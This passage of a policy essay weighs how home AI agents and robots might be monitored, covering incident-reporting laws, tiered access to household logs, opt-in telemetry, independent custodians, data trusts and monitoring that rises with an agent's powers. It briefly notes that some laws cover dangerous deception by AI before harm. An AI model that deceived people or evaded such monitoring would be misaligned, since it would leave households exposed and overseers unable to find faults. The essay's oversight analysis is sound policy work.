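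All of the reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows or should have recognised, as they do for cars and medical devices. The laws also largely leave out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover some dangerous deception before anyone is hurt, but a robot that nearly dropped boiling water on a child would fall outside all three laws.

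### Limiting access by detail and by number

Most of these laws focus on whether a company may collect data or must report an incident. Chan and colleagues also consider who should have access to existing records. They propose limiting how much detail a person can see and how many records they can open.

The records could be aggregated into totals, de-identified to describe single cases without names, or identifiable. A person with access might see all records, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records requested for a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues argue that access should be the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose. An independent adjudicator could approve requests to identify someone.

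Suppose a robot's developer wants to know whether an update has made robots leave the stove on in any of 100,000 homes.

| Task | Detail | Records | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a problem | Aggregated | All 100,000 homes | 14 cases since the update |
| Find the cause | De-identified | The 14 that match an approved search | The robot's actions around each stove |
| Settle an injury claim | Identifiable | One, on request | The full log of the injured person's home |

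The engineer sees more detail only as the search narrows to fewer homes. With unlimited access, the same engineer could have browsed all 100,000 logs, much as Ring's employee browsed customers' recordings. The scheme would also keep a list of searches that an auditor could check.

The scheme has limits. A log without names can still identify a family. An adjudicator would be too slow if the gas were still on, so the robot itself would have to warn the household. Access rules also bind a company's staff more effectively than courts, hackers or a new owner. The company in this example still holds 100,000 logs, and the scheme works better if somebody else holds them or they stay in the homes.

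### Five proposals

Several groups have proposed rules that could apply to home agents, though some were meant for cars or ordinary software. A good rule would let developers find rare faults without revealing much about a household. It should also keep working when many people opt out and when competitors try to attract customers by monitoring less.

| Proposal | Finds rare faults? | How much it exposes | Survives opt-outs? | Survives competition? |
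|---|---|---|---|---|
| No telemetry without opt-in | Slowly | Nothing from homes that decline | Poorly | The privacy does, but the monitoring may not |
| Small recorder that the household owns | Only if somebody notices and shares | Very little outside the home | Partly | Yes, because it is cheap and private |
| Compulsory reports with a duty to look | Yes, for listed events | Little with a short list, a lot with a broad duty | Yes | Yes, if the law covers every seller |
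| Independent custodian | Yes, if enough homes take part | Less to the developer, but much to the custodian | Only if people trust it or must take part | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Requirements that rise with the agent's powers | Yes, for the riskiest tasks | Most from the most powerful agents | Yes, for those tasks | Only if companies can't choose their own level |

Many of the programmers who objected to Google's plan for Go wanted telemetry only from people who opted in, and the EU's consent rule often has the same effect. Requiring opt-in gives households the most control, but developers then take much longer to find rare faults. If 35% of 100,000 homes agreed, which is Adjust's 2025 figure for Apple's prompt, a developer would need about 860 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million mistake. At 4%, Flurry's early figure, it would need more than 20 years. Data from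 volunteers could still expose common faults, as it did for Go.

A small recorder owned by the household would apply the approach of the Driver Privacy Act to homes. It would be best at explaining accidents that somebody already knows about, and it couldn't show that the same small mistake had occurred in 50 other homes. Because nothing would leave the home automatically, people would have little reason to turn it off, but those who share recordings may still differ from those who don't. The main privacy risk would come from other people in the house.

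For cars, Consumer Reports favours a broad duty to look for faults, and the NTSB favours automatic signals for a short list of events. Sidhu and colleagues argue that AI needs common monitoring guidelines and a standard template for incident reports. With compulsory signals from all 100,000 homes, a developer could expect to find the one-in-10-million mistake within about 300 days, but only if the software recognised it. Under a broader duty, the developer might also find unlisted faults, such as the biscuits containing nuts, but it would have to search through data about ordinary family life.

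Chan and colleagues mention data trusts as another way to reduce the risks of logging. In a data trust, users or representatives accountable to them would decide how others may use the data. The trustees could refuse to let a developer train on safety records, and they could include someone to represent nannies and other people who never bought the robot. They would also have less reason than a developer to avoid looking for faults, because they would have no sales to lose by finding one.

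US aviation has used independent custodians for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report safety problems, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. Airlines also pool data from routine flights in a programme where MITRE, a nonprofit, searches the combined data for hazards. A custodian of robot telemetry would do similar work, but with data about people at home rather than at work.

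A trust planned for Toronto is a less encouraging example. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an independent trust to oversee data from sensors in a new waterfront district. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser when she learned that other companies in the district might not have to remove identifying details as soon as they collected the data. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020. Cavoukian's objection applies to home agents too, because a trustee can't lose or hand over recordings that stay in the home.

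A custodian would protect households if a developer filed for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026. But it would hold data from many developers in one place, which would attract hackers, and courts could order it to hand over records. A custodian would do more for safety if people trusted it enough to take part. If the share of homes reporting data rose from 20% to 60%, the time to find the one-in-10-million mistake would fall from 1,500 days to 500.

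Chan and colleagues also suggest monitoring agents more thoroughly as their activities become riskier. They compare this with financial markets, where a US regulator collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold. Requiring reports of stove faults only from robots that use the stove would follow the same principle. The AI Act already takes a version of this approach, but it classifies systems mainly by their intended use or product type. Two agents with the same intended use can have very different powers if only one can spend money.

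Companies would have an incentive to understate what their agents can do, so the levels should depend on an agent's actual abilities, such as unlocking a door or making payments above a certain amount. Those abilities can change after the sale. If a family connects its agent to a bank account, the agent becomes riskier, and the software should show the family what it will start reporting before the connection takes effect.
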